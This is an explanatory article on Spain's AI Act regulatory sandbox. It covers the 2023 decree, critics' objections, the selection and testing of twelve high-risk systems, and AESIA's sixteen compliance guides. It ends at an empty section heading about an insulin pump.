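# Spain's AI Act regulatory sandbox under Royal Decree 817/2023

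## From the 2022 pilot to the Royal Decree of November 2023

Spain's AI regulatory sandbox was a supervised trial in which companies adapted AI systems to the requirements of the EU's AI Act before those requirements applied. The Spanish government presented the project with the European Commission in June 2022, gave it a legal basis in Royal Decree 817/2023 in November 2023, opened it to applicants in December 2024 and closed it in June 2026. It was the first sandbox for the Act in any EU country. Its main product was to be a set of practical guides for every company that has to comply with the Act.

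### High-risk systems and sandboxes

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in mid-2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act bans a handful of practices and leaves most AI systems with light duties or none. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. A system belongs to that class if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its purpose lies in one of eight sensitive fields, which include education, employment, policing, border control and essential services such as credit. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system and markets it under its own name, must meet seven requirements:

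- Risk management (Article 9): identify the system's risks, reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use.
- Data and data governance (Article 10): train, validate and test the system on data that meet quality criteria.
- Technical documentation (Article 11): keep a current file on the system's design and its compliance.
- Record-keeping (Article 12): build the system so that it logs events automatically.
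- Transparency (Article 13): give deployers, the organisations that use the system, clear instructions and enough information to interpret its output.
- Human oversight (Article 14): design the system so that people can supervise it while it runs.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): reach an appropriate level of each and hold it over the system's life.

Before selling a system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements. Afterwards, the provider must collect and review data on its performance (post-market monitoring). The requirements are worded generally. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, and a small company without a legal department has few ways to find out what qualifies. The Spanish guides were meant to explain how to meet such requirements.

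A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which companies develop or test a product under a public authority's supervision. The best-known examples are in financial technology and usually include some relief from the rules. Arellano Toledo, in *El sandbox regulatorio en España para la implementación del Reglamento Europeo*, cites a standard definition in which firms try out new ideas while exempt from certain requirements.

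Companies in Spain's AI sandbox remained bound by all their existing legal duties. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, called the project "sui generis" in its review of the draft decree, *Informe sobre el proyecto de Real Decreto que establece un entorno controlado* (2023). It said that taking part had the opposite effect of an exemption, because companies submitted to legal requirements that were not yet in force. In its *Nota informativa* (2023), the law firm ECIJA wrongly told clients that the sandbox would let companies test innovations without the risk of breaching the applicable rules, and it defined the sandbox in terms that belong to financial regulation. Later in the document, the firm correctly listed the duty to pass any conformity assessment that sector law requires.

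SEDIA, the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, ran the sandbox from within the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation and later from within that ministry's successor. AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, is a separate state agency with its own legal personality, assets and management. Parliament provided for it in the budget law for 2022, and the government approved its statute in August 2023 through *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), published in the BOE, Spain's official gazette. The sandbox decree followed less than three months later, but it made SEDIA the competent authority. AESIA later published the guides.

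### The Brussels presentation and its timetable

Spain and the Commission presented the pilot on 27 June 2022 at the Commission's headquarters in Brussels, under the title "Bringing the AI Regulation Forward". According to CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, and Nadia Calviño, then Spain's first vice-president, opened the event remotely. CEN-CENELEC's director for digital standards spoke on a panel about small companies. The standards bodies had a direct interest because the harmonised European standards for the AI Act were still to be written in 2022, and a company that follows such standards can presume that it meets the legal requirements they cover.

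The European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022) sets out the pilot's aims. The pilot would bring regulators and AI companies together to work out how to apply the future requirements, along with conformity assessments and post-market duties. That experience would be used to produce guidelines for companies, especially small ones and start-ups, and methods of control for the national authorities supervising them. The Commission hoped this would help make the law workable within two years. Other member states could follow or join, and the Commission raised the possibility of a pan-European sandbox. The budget was about €4.3 million over roughly three years, from Spain's EU recovery funds.

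Tests were due to begin in October 2022, and Spain planned to publish the results in the second half of 2023, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU.

The sandbox missed both dates. In October 2022 it had no legal basis, no call for applicants and no participants. The first call came on 20 December 2024, and the ministry presented it as fulfilling a promise its minister had made that October (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024). *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) announced the start of the sandbox in April 2025, two and a half years after the date given in Brussels. The ministry held the closing event on 12 June 2026, also about two and a half years late (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026).

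An official explanation for the delay is hard to find, but the dates of the legal texts explain part of it. The decree relies on a power in Spain's Startups Law, which dates from 21 December 2022, two months after the tests should have begun. It takes as its reference a version of the AI Act dated 25 November 2022. So in October 2022 SEDIA had neither the statutory power nor the version of the AI Act that it later used. The draft decree did not appear until May 2023. A general election that July left Spain with a caretaker government, which by law may handle only ordinary business except in cases of urgency or general interest. The government cited that rule in the decree's preamble, so the election was clearly an obstacle, but how long it delayed the decree is a guess.

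None of this explains the thirteen months between the decree and the first call. It would have been sensible to wait for the final text of the Act, which arrived in mid-2024. But the ministry's announcement of the call, a natural place to give that reason, instead emphasized that a promise had been kept.

Outsiders had trouble telling how far the project had got. Arellano Toledo, a legal scholar in Madrid, wrote in 2023 that companies would take part or were already taking part, and she expected measurable results within months. She also reported that Spain hoped to draw on experience from the sandbox to get the Act passed during its presidency. The EU institutions reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, a month after Spain published the decree, but no company had yet entered the sandbox, so its results came too late to shape the law.

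### The draft and its critics

The ministry put the draft decree out for consultation in May 2023. CECU (2023), a Spanish federation of consumer associations, welcomed the chance to comment but complained about the deadline. The ministry had justified the deadline by citing the urgency of the project, which had been announced eleven months earlier. The draft CECU commented on had at least 36 articles, but the version the CNMC received on 5 July had 30.

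The competition authority, the CNMC, feared that the sandbox would favour its participants. They would adapt their products with the regulator's help and leave with a certificate, putting them ahead of their rivals when the Act applied. They might also gain information that others lacked, or influence the sandbox's guides to suit their own way of working. Because companies were volunteering at their own expense, the CNMC inferred that they expected something in return. It wanted objective admission criteria and enough places for nearly everyone who applied. It also wanted SEDIA to publish what it learned promptly and in detail, in guides that only public authorities would write.

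The government accepted most of the CNMC's requests on definitions. The final text, BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023), defines foundation models, which the July draft did not, and describes what a safety component is. The government also dropped three provisions the CNMC had objected to: the exclusion of systems built purely for scientific research, a scoring bonus for public bodies, and a clause that would have allowed later calls to be run with a preference for applicants of a given size.

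The government conceded much less on access. Applicants still had to be resident or established in Spain, users still had to be legal persons, and each provider could still enter only one system. The government cited public order and public health to justify the residence rule. The CNMC had already found the public order argument weak, since the Act would soon apply across the EU, and the rule is also hard to reconcile with the pan-European sandbox announced in Brussels. The selection criteria stayed broad, with their weights to be set in each call. Article 18 allows SEDIA to use third parties to write the guides, the opposite of what the CNMC had recommended.

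CECU was more concerned that Spain might end up testing products that would be illegal within months. The draft took its list of high-risk systems from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, while committees of the European Parliament had just voted to ban some of the systems on that list. CECU's main examples were tools that predict whether an individual will commit a crime, and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Annex II of the final decree still lists both as high-risk systems eligible for the sandbox, although the decree excludes police use of live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions that include terrorist threats and searches for victims. CECU was partly right, since the Act as adopted bans predicting whether an individual will commit a crime when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality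 traits, but it permits identification from recorded footage under conditions.

CECU made several other requests to protect people affected by the systems, and the government turned down most of them. It had asked for an assessment of each system's impact on fundamental rights. Article 11 does not require one, and the impact report required by Article 12 concerns the gender gap. This looks like a missed opportunity, because the final Act obliges public bodies and some private deployers to carry out a fundamental rights assessment, and Spain could have tried it out in the sandbox. CECU had also asked for either strict liability or a shift in the burden of proof to the participant when someone suffers harm, arguing that victims can rarely show what went wrong inside an opaque system. Article 17 keeps ordinary fault-based liability. The government also rejected the request to delete "sufficiently"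 from the duty to make systems "sufficiently transparent", although it added a reference to avoiding discriminatory bias to the same clause.

Some changes did match CECU's position. CECU had criticised the omission of insurance from the high-risk list, and the final version includes life and health insurance, though with the kind of exemption for small firms that CECU disliked elsewhere in the list. The group of expert advisers, at first limited to helping participants, gained a role in improving the guides. Civil society, however, gained no seat. CECU had asked for consumers and affected groups to join the monitoring commission of public authorities proposed in the May draft, but the final decree has no such commission.

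In the spring of 2023, AI governance researchers saw the project as an inexpensive way to try safeguards stronger than the Act's own. They proposed outside audits, red teaming (simulated attacks that expose a system's weaknesses) with help from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and a shared database of incidents. They also wanted the state to learn to evaluate the most powerful models, identified by the computing power used to train them. The decree requires none of these measures. Participants assess themselves, and SEDIA examines their documents and can demand specific tests. SEDIA could have used that power to require something like red teaming, but it was not obliged to.

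The incident reporting rules were weaker than either CECU or the researchers had wanted. Under Article 15, a participant must quickly tell SEDIA of any serious incident that could amount to a breach of the law, and show what it has done to reduce the risk. SEDIA passes the report to the sector regulator where there is one, and may remove the participant from the sandbox. It does not gain the power to switch the system off, which CECU had asked about. The BOE text also oddly defines an "incident" as a failure to follow procedures without harmful consequences, which on a literal reading excludes the cases that matter most.

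The ministry began looking for participants before the decree was issued. From 2 to 31 October 2023, it ran a pre-registration with one list for companies and another for prospective expert advisers (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, *Open the pre-registration process for the participation of entities and experts*, 2023). Signing up gave no advantage in the later call, so the pre-registration served only to gauge interest. Those who signed up then waited almost fourteen months for the call.

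### The legal design of the decree

The cabinet approved the decree on 7 November 2023. The approval enabled SEDIA to open a call for companies, as esmartcity.es (2023) reported the next day. The decree appeared in the official gazette on 9 November and took effect a day later.

The sandbox's legal basis is Article 16 of Ley 28/2022, the Startups Law, which allows the government to create controlled test environments for limited periods to evaluate innovations in regulated activities or try alternative forms of supervision. The law requires an overriding reason of general interest and sets conditions such as transparency, equal access and minimal distortion of competition. The sandbox fits this law slightly awkwardly, since Spain wanted to test a law more than an innovation. The CNMC noticed a similar mismatch with Spain's recovery plan, which provided the money and describes AI sandboxes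 as places where authorities relax the rules in a controlled way.

The law under test was also unfinished. By November 2023 the Council and the Parliament had each published a version of the AI Act and were negotiating a common text. The government chose the Council's text of 25 November 2022 and attached its list of high-risk uses as Annex II. CECU had argued for adding the Parliament committees' changes, so that the sandbox would test rules closer to the eventual compromise. The government instead undertook, in Annex I, to update the participants' technical documents whenever the negotiations produced a significant change. The choice did little harm for the seven requirements, because they kept their subjects and article numbers in the final Act. It mattered more for provisions missing from the Council's version, most clearly the fundamental rights assessment.

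As well as high-risk systems, the decree admits general-purpose systems, which perform broad functions such as generating text or recognising images, and foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. The government reasoned that a general-purpose system can easily become part of a high-risk one. The CNMC had already objected that treating the three categories as equally eligible made little sense, because nearly all the requirements in the proposal applied only to high-risk systems, but the government kept all three.

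Participants receive no payment in money or in kind, and they supply their own staff time. The CNMC quoted the Commission's estimate that compliance costs €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system, with wide variation. Users, which the AI Act now calls deployers, may take part only alongside the provider of the system they use.

Under Articles 4 and 16, existing law continues to apply. If sector law requires a conformity assessment before a product goes on sale, the participant must still pass it. Data protection and intellectual property law also apply in full, and by accepting a place a company acknowledges that it complies with both. The self-assessment at the end of the tests has no legal effect outside the sandbox, so a company could not present the result to a regulator as proof of conformity with the AI Act.

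Under Article 17, the provider and the user, if there is one, are liable for harm that anyone suffers from the system in the sandbox if it results from a breach of duty or from fault, negligence or intent. The state neither indemnifies them nor protects them from liability. This changes little for a company that was going to sell its product anyway, but it removes one of the usual reasons to join a sandbox.

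In return, participants get confidentiality under Article 18, which covers their business plans, trade secrets, intellectual property and everything they hand over during the self-assessment. SEDIA may use completely anonymised information in guides and conclusions, but it needs a company's consent to present that company's practice as an example. The guides remain confidential until SEDIA decides to release them. CECU had found the draft's reference to Spain's transparency law inadequate and asked for stronger guarantees of openness, but the final article omits the reference. These rules make the results harder to check, because readers of a guide cannot trace its advice back to the system that prompted it unless the company agreed.

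Article 27 creates a body of independent experts to help participants meet the requirements and assess themselves. SEDIA appoints these experts from universities, professional bodies, associations and business. They are unpaid and may not be participants. Under Article 29, other public authorities, such as a regulator responsible for the product under test, may attend as observers only if SEDIA invites them. Observers can issue opinions and warnings when a participant seems about to break a rule, but the article gives them no power to stop it.

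SEDIA had to run all of this with its existing resources. The final text shows some signs of haste. Article 21, for instance, cites Article 15 for the confidentiality rules, which were there in the May draft but are in Article 18 of the version published in the BOE.

The guides had been the project's selling point since its presentation in Brussels, but Article 22 provides only that SEDIA "may" offer them, at a time of its choosing. CECU had objected to this wording in the draft and asked for a reasonable deadline. The second additional provision does require SEDIA to publish a report on its website, but sets no date for it. The report must contain conclusions on how the sandbox went, good practices and recommendations, which could also feed into European standards work.

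## Selecting and testing the twelve systems, 2024 to 2026

SEDIA opened the first call for participants on 20 December 2024, several months after the AI Act became law. The delay let companies prepare for the adopted Act instead of the Council's 2022 draft. SEDIA also narrowed the sandbox to high-risk systems, leaving out the decree's other two categories, as the CNMC's objection had implied it should.

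### The rules of the call

SEDIA presented the rules at an information day on 9 January 2025. The call offered places to twelve providers, according to the slides, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025). Their systems had to belong to one of the sensitive fields in Annex III of the Act or to one of three groups of regulated products: machinery, medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices, which analyse samples such as blood. The call excluded AI in other regulated products that the Act covers, such as toys and lifts.

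A provider had to own the intellectual property in its system and be based in Spain, although a private company from elsewhere in the EU could apply if it had ties to a Spanish one. Every application had to include between one and five small firms or startups, so a large company needed smaller partners. Users and development partners could join only if their provider won a place.

Each system had to be on the market, in service, or at least at technology readiness level 6. The scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed only the basic principles, to 9, where the technology is proven in real operation. At level 6, the developer has demonstrated the technology in a realistic environment. This minimum was sensible because human oversight and logging are hard to test on a laboratory prototype.

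SEDIA scored the applications out of 100:

| Criterion | Maximum | Minimum to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation or technological complexity | 20 | 10 |
| Social, business or public-interest impact | 30 | 15 |
| Explainability and transparency of the algorithm | 5 | none |
| Alignment with Spain's Digital Rights Charter | 5 | none |
| Maturity of the system | 5 | none |
| Quality of the technical report | 10 | none |
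| Type of entity (for example small firms, startups, users and partners) | 25 | none |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

An application with 9 points for innovation and full marks for everything else would total 89 and still fail, because it missed the minimum for innovation. An application with 10 points for innovation, 15 for impact and 25 for the type of entity would total 50, so it could pass even with zero for explainability, digital rights, maturity and the technical report.

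These weights are odd for a trial of the AI Act. Transparency is one of the Act's seven requirements, yet explainability counted for a fifth as much as the type of organisation applying. SEDIA could have argued that already transparent systems had less to gain from the sandbox, and that difficult cases would do more to improve the guides. The 25 points for type of entity are harder to defend, because they seem to restore the preference by size that the government had dropped from the draft decree.

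### Forty-four applications

Applications were originally open from 23 December to 23 January. Three days before the deadline, SEDIA extended it to 30 January because companies had been unable to file through the ministry's online portal. The ministry's *Resolución sobre ampliación del plazo para la presentación de solicitudes* (2025) attributes the fault to the transfer of units from the old economics ministry.

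SEDIA received 44 applications and, in the ministry's list of 7 February 2025, gave 22 applicants ten working days to correct their documents. The technical report needed correcting in 18 cases. Four medical applicants had a problem with the report in which the competent authority confirms that the product complies with sector law. Nine of the twelve participants were among the 22, so errors in the first submission were a poor guide to an applicant's chances.

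SEDIA received 44 applications. It admitted 41 to scoring, according to the ministry's *Resolución de la Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) of 6 March. It rejected two duplicates, from Quanta of Meaning and Tinámica, and an application from the National Institute of Public Administration, which was not the provider of an AI system.

The ministry's English account of the closing event, *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), wrongly attributes the 44 applications to 18 small and medium-sized firms and 6 startups. That makes only 24 organisations, and the applicants also included Airbus, Banco de Sabadell and Galicia's public health service. The ministry's April 2025 announcement uses the same numbers for the firms expected at the sandbox's first meeting, so they count participants, including the partners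 in each application. Twenty-four small firms across twelve systems also fits the rule of one to five per application.

### Who got in

SEDIA published its proposed selection on 3 April 2025 and confirmed it on 24 April. In between, two rejected applicants, Ubikare Zainketak and Findspo, filed objections, which SEDIA dismissed without publishing its reasons. The final decision, the ministry's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), lists the score of every application that SEDIA graded and a reason code for every rejection. Applicants might have expected less disclosure, given the decree's confidentiality rules.

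The basic rule was to take the two best applications in each field, provided they met the minimum scores. Eleven of the twelve participants below were chosen this way.

| Participant | What the system does | Field | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedomena Artificial Intelligence | Rates people's creditworthiness from their bank transactions | Access to services | 77.00 |
| Galician ICT research centre (FCITICG) | Processes transcripts of emergency communications at Galicia's 112 centre | Access to services | 65.45 |
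| Veridas | Checks buyers' ages at vending machines that sell products such as tobacco | Biometrics | 78.85 |
| Herta Security | Identifies many people at once in crowds by facial recognition | Biometrics | 72.13 |
| Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants on the InfoJobs site by how well their CVs match a vacancy | Employment | 77.08 |
| Shakers Global Solutions | Matches freelancers with company projects | Employment | 53.98 |
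| Imotion Analytics | Detects incidents and anomalies in transport infrastructure in real time | Critical infrastructure | 81.50 |
| Loradix Red | Protects data traffic to and from the remote management of electricity distribution | Critical infrastructure | 71.08 |
| Airbus Operations | Answers operators' questions from a standard operating instruction | Machinery | 63.33 |
| Tucuvi Care | Monitors patients through automated telephone calls | Medical devices | 69.60 |
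| Bit&Brain Technologies | Helps treat and prevent sleep problems with data from wearable devices | Medical devices | 68.20 |
| Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of metabolic diseases from clinical, laboratory and genetic data | In vitro diagnostics | 60.45 |

The twelfth place went to Made of Genes under a different rule. The ministry's *Propuesta de resolución de la convocatoria para el acceso al entorno controlado* (2025) cites Article 8 of the decree, which calls for a varied selection of systems. Made of Genes ranked behind three other applicants in medical devices, but its product falls under a separate EU regulation for in vitro diagnostics, so SEDIA selected it as the best system of that type.

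Galicia's health service lost out with its proposal for a generative AI tool to search and analyse patients' records. It scored 67.47, higher than four of the twelve winners, but came third in its field. Shakers won a place with 53.98 because its field, employment, was weaker. Six of the eight applicants that SEDIA rejected on ranking alone had scored higher than Shakers. Ranking applicants within each field made sense because the project was meant to produce guidance for every kind of high-risk system, and a ranking by score alone would have filled more of the places with medical products.

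Of the other 21 rejected applications, eleven missed a minimum score. One of these was for Horus ML's AItheroscope, a medical system that earned 59.72 points overall but missed the minimum for innovation, as in the worked example above. SEDIA rejected nine more because their documents did not show that the system was high-risk. The last was for a second system from Herta Security, since each provider could enter only one.

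Nine companies wanted to rehearse compliance with the high-risk rules but could not show that the rules applied to them. Some may have misread the Act, but SEDIA's materials were also confusing. Its slides described high-risk systems using the adopted Act, while the resolution applied the decree's definition, which came from the Council's draft. One of the nine applications was for SMOWL, a tool for supervising online exams, although SEDIA's slides had listed the monitoring of prohibited behaviour in exams as a high-risk use. The mismatch between the two texts might explain the rejection, or the application might have been poor; the reason code is not enough to tell which.

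### The fields nobody tested

No system from education, law enforcement, justice or migration entered the sandbox. Of the 41 applications SEDIA assessed, only two concerned education, two migration and asylum, and one law, justice and democratic processes. None of the five both qualified as high-risk and reached the minimum scores. EDT Partners' education system scored highest of the five, at 39.73.

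This gap covers most of the fields in which public authorities use AI on people who cannot opt out, such as suspects and asylum seekers. The sandbox therefore did not test tools for predicting crime, one of CECU's two main worries about the draft.

The sandbox did admit a system for remote biometric identification, CECU's other worry. Herta Security's BioSurveillance uses facial recognition, and the ministry described it as designed to identify several people at once in busy, fast-changing places. Whether such a product is legal depends heavily on who uses it and whether it works live or on recordings. The ministry's description covers neither point, although the decree excluded most live use by the police.

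The Airbus system, by contrast, may not be high-risk. It is a web application that uses Google's Gemini model to answer questions about a document that the operator selects. Under the Act, AI in machinery is high-risk if it is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and an assistant for reading instructions is not an obvious example of either. SEDIA may have had good reasons to treat it as high-risk, since a wrong answer about an operating procedure could be dangerous, but it did not publish them. Airbus was the only machinery applicant left to score after SEDIA found that the other two had not shown their systems to be high-risk.

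### Five phases of testing

SEDIA planned the tests to last twelve to thirteen months. The slides divide them into five phases, which put Articles 11 to 14 of the decree into practice. Participants started by learning the requirements and finished by monitoring a system in use.

1. **Training.** Participants studied the requirements through a course on each draft guide, by video or in person. The expert advisers could add masterclasses at any stage.
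2. **Gap analysis.** Each participant's system went through a diagnosis to find where it fell short of the Act. The participant then agreed an adaptation plan with measures, weekly goals, an estimate of the effort and a calendar.
3. **Adaptation.** The provider changed the system in short development cycles, with user tests and help from the advisers, and stayed in constant contact with SEDIA.
4. **Self-assessment.** The participant checked its system against each guide, signed a declaration of compliance and handed over its technical documentation and monitoring plan. SEDIA and AESIA were to examine the papers. AESIA or another body was then to run a simulated conformity assessment.
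5. **Post-market monitoring.** The participant completed its plan for collecting data on the system in use, SEDIA reviewed the plan for possible risks, and the participant began to carry it out.

The decree's confidentiality rules cover the faults that participants actually found, so this example is hypothetical. A gap analysis of Dedomena's credit-rating system might find that the logs do not record which transactions led to a low rating, which would be a problem under Article 12 of the Act. The adaptation plan would then set a date for better logging, and the company would have to document the change before declaring compliance.

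The simulated conformity assessment was the most informative step in the plan because an outside body was to assess the systems as it would under the Act. In the other steps, participants judged their own work or SEDIA read their documents. The simulation would give some idea of whether companies that believe they comply really do. In its statements on the closing event, the ministry did not report how many systems passed or which requirements caused the most trouble, though a table of those results would reveal no trade secrets.

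Those statements are also inconsistent about what happened at this stage. One version of the ministry's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes the last part of the programme as "verification" of compliance with the AI Act, while the other describes it as "support" for compliance. Verification implies that an authority checked the systems and was satisfied. Because the ministry published no findings, "support" is the safer reading.

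### Advisers and authorities

In June 2025 SEDIA appointed forty expert advisers, twenty women and twenty men, through another *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). Each had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Forty advisers is a generous number for twelve systems, though volunteers with other jobs may not have had much time. The resolution lists their names without employers or specialities, so outsiders can't easily check their independence or see which fields they covered.

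The advisers were appointed about two months after the sandbox began, so they were not formally in place when the training started. The delay probably did little harm, because their main role, according to the slides, was in the adaptation phase.

Several regulators also took part. In *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025), the ministry named AESIA, the data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency as examples. The Bank of Spain was presumably interested in credit rating, and the data protection agency in facial recognition. The ministry did not mention Spain's medicines agency, although three of the twelve systems were medical products. The agency may still have been involved, since the list gave only examples. The ministry also did not say what the regulators did, so it is unclear whether they tested anything or only commented on documents.

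### Eleven diplomas

The ministry closed the sandbox in Madrid on 12 June 2026, after about fourteen months, which was close to the planned duration. María González Veracruz, the secretary of state who headed SEDIA, handed out diplomas to the advisers and for the eleven systems that had completed the programme. A representative of the Commission's AI Office, which helps to enforce the Act, also spoke.

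A diploma recorded that a company had finished but did not certify that its system complied with the AI Act. According to the earlier slides, companies that finished would receive proof that they had taken part and an evaluation report on their participation. This certified less than the CNMC had feared, but a company that has gone through a gap analysis and a practice assessment with the regulator does have a head start.

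One of the twelve systems did not finish, and the ministry did not name it or give a reason in either version of its closing statement. The provider may have withdrawn, which the rules allowed at any time, SEDIA may have removed it, or it may have failed to complete the work. The date is also uncertain. In December 2025 the ministry listed all twelve organisations as having been part of the project, but that could include one that had already left. The reason matters because a company giving up over the cost of compliance would be a much more important finding than one dropping its product.

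The ministry also did not say at the closing what the work had cost the participants. SEDIA should have some of this information, since every adaptation plan was supposed to include an estimate of effort. Even an anonymous range would help small companies budget for the Act and help others check the Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000.

The public cost is clearer. One version of the closing statement put the investment at about €4.3 million, as budgeted, or roughly €360,000 for each system selected. That is some fifty times the Commission's estimate, though the comparison is a little unfair because the money also paid for guides that any company can use. The project's value depends mostly on those guides, since helping twelve providers to comply could hardly justify the sum.

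González Veracruz told the audience that the sandbox had shown "that it is possible to innovate while we regulate". The closing statements offer little evidence for this except that eleven systems finished. The decree requires a report of conclusions, which applicants were also promised in the slides. That report could provide better evidence, but it is unclear whether it exists. The ministry did not mention it in either version of its closing statement, and the next steps AESIA presented at the event were to publish and promote the guides and open new sandboxes.

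## The sixteen technical guides

AESIA published the guides in December 2025, eight months after the sandbox began and six months before it closed. Each is dated 10 December, and the minister, Óscar López, announced them the next day.

### Origins and revisions

SEDIA had preliminary versions of the guides ready before the tests started to explain the Act's duties to the participants. In Guide 2, AESIA (2025) credits the final texts to SEDIA, the participants, the expert advisers, several prospective regulators and "technical assistance", which presumably means outside consultants. If so, SEDIA used its power to bring in third parties, against the CNMC's recommendation.

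It is hard to tell how much the participants changed the guides, because the preliminary versions were confidential and outsiders cannot compare them with the published ones. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, the guides contain the conclusions of the sandbox. In the English edition of Guide 16, however, AESIA (2025) writes that the recommended measures come from good practice in the software industry and that unnamed national and European bodies have validated them. The clearest sign of the participants' influence is a part of the checklists where companies can enter their own measures. It exists because experience had shown that companies might already be using equally valid ones.

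AESIA has also described the sandbox in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Its announcement, *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), presents the sandbox as a place to test systems under real conditions, while Guide 16 calls it "a theoretical testing environment" that concentrates on training, support and advice. The second description fits the five planned phases better.

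By December, the participants had been able to use the material for training and gap analysis. In its announcement, AESIA refers to the conformity simulations as if they had already happened, but on the planned schedule some of the work in the last phases should still have been unfinished. Lessons from that work could have improved Guide 3, on conformity assessment, and Guide 13, on post-market monitoring.

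AESIA does not seem to have published a revised edition of the guides. The English versions have the same date as the Spanish ones. In June 2026, AESIA was still promising on the guides' web page, *Resources for using AI* (2025), to update them once the EU approved the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws.

The guides first came out only in Spanish, as the law firm Covington noted. The later English edition is a rough translation. In Guide 2, the Spanish word for "section" sometimes becomes "aloof". More seriously, the Spanish text warns that a faulty insulin pump can endanger the patient's life, while the English text (AESIA, 2025) warns of danger to "the person responsible for the deployment", which in this example is the hospital. Companies that rely on the English edition should check important passages against the Spanish.

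### Structure

AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the guides in three blocks. Guides 1 and 2 introduce the Act to newcomers, Guides 3 to 15 each explain one duty, and Guide 16 is a manual for the checklists. The page counts below come from the law firm Alston & Bird.

| Guide | Subject | AI Act article | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to the Act | Whole Act | 26 |
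| 2 | Examples and definitions | 3 | 21 |
| 3 | Conformity assessment | 43 | 47 |
| 4 | Quality management | 17 | 44 |
| 5 | Risk management | 9 | 63 |
| 6 | Human oversight | 14 | 36 |
| 7 | Data and data governance | 10 | 79 |
| 8 | Transparency | 13 | 56 |
| 9 | Accuracy | 15 | 62 |
| 10 | Robustness | 15 | 73 |
| 11 | Cybersecurity | 15 | 79 |
| 12 | Record-keeping | 12 | 34 |
| 13 | Post-market monitoring | 72 | 38 |
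| 14 | Reporting serious incidents | 73 | 25 |
| 15 | Technical documentation | 11 | 62 |
| 16 | Checklist manual | Several | 16 |

AESIA's guides total 761 pages, with some overlap. Guide 4, for example, has sections on data, risk management and post-market monitoring, which also have their own guides. This is partly because Article 17 of the Act makes all three part of a provider's quality management system.

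### Risk management: from Article 9 to a score

Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until what remains is acceptable, but it does not define "acceptable". In Guide 5, AESIA (2025) turns the article into a procedure:

1. Set a "risk appetite", the highest level of risk that the company will accept.
2. Describe the system's context, including the rights it could affect.
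3. List the system's components, the threats to each one and the harm that could follow.
4. Score each risk by multiplying its impact, from 1 to 5, by its probability, from 1 to 3.
5. Compare the score with the risk appetite, then reduce, avoid, transfer or accept the risk.

AESIA illustrates this with a system that recommends employees for promotion. One risk, a leak of their personal data, scores 4 for impact and 3 for probability, because the database has no access controls. Multiplied, these give 12 out of a possible 15. The company's limit is 4, so it has to add protections, such as role-based access rights, until the score is within the limit. The annexes list common components, risks and controls, and an accompanying Excel file works through two cases in full.

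This is a usable starting point for a company that has never managed risk formally. But AESIA describes the scoring as qualitative and subjective, so two companies could score the same risk very differently.

Two pieces of the advice also fit Article 9 badly. AESIA lists buying insurance as one way to "transfer" a risk. Insurance protects the company's finances but leaves the employee or patient exposed, and Article 9 mentions only better design, controls, information and training. In the English edition, AESIA (2025) also allows companies to scale their measures to the cost, whereas Article 9 requires them to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. AESIA does ask for special attention to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a company could still use cost to justify doing less.

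### Human oversight: from Article 14 to thirty-two documents

In Guide 6, AESIA (2025) explains each paragraph of Article 14 and matches it with measures. The provider should build an interface through which both specialists and non-specialists can monitor the system. The provider and the deployer each need a governance model that sets out roles, procedures and training. The deployer chooses how much autonomy the system gets. A person can approve every action in advance ("human in the loop"), which AESIA generally recommends for high-risk systems, or be able to reverse actions afterwards ("human on the loop"). Either way, people must be able to switch the system off immediately.

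The guide's best idea is a "forced error" mode, which tests whether human oversight works. Most of the guide's other measures establish only that oversight exists. Article 14 requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. In forced error mode, which works only in a test environment, the system deliberately produces some wrong answers, and the deployer checks whether staff notice.

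The guide ends with 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare. Twenty-four cover how the system meets the other requirements, such as data governance and cybersecurity, and how staff can monitor this. Only the other eight cover the governance model, forced errors, the level of autonomy and the stop mechanism. AESIA presents the list as help with the compulsory technical documentation, not as an extra duty, but a small company could easily read it as a list of required documents.

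Guide 6 also needed more careful editing. AESIA introduces it as a guide to transparency, apparently because someone reused text from Guide 8. A passage on biometrics could do real harm by defining "identification" as a search through a complete database and "recognition" as a search within a limited group. AESIA then stresses that the Act refers to identification. The Act's definition, which AESIA reproduces in Guide 2, requires only a comparison with people in a database of any size. A company that matches faces in a crowd against a short watch list could therefore wrongly conclude that it is exempt from the rule that two people must confirm each match.

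### The insulin pump, from risk to adaptation plan

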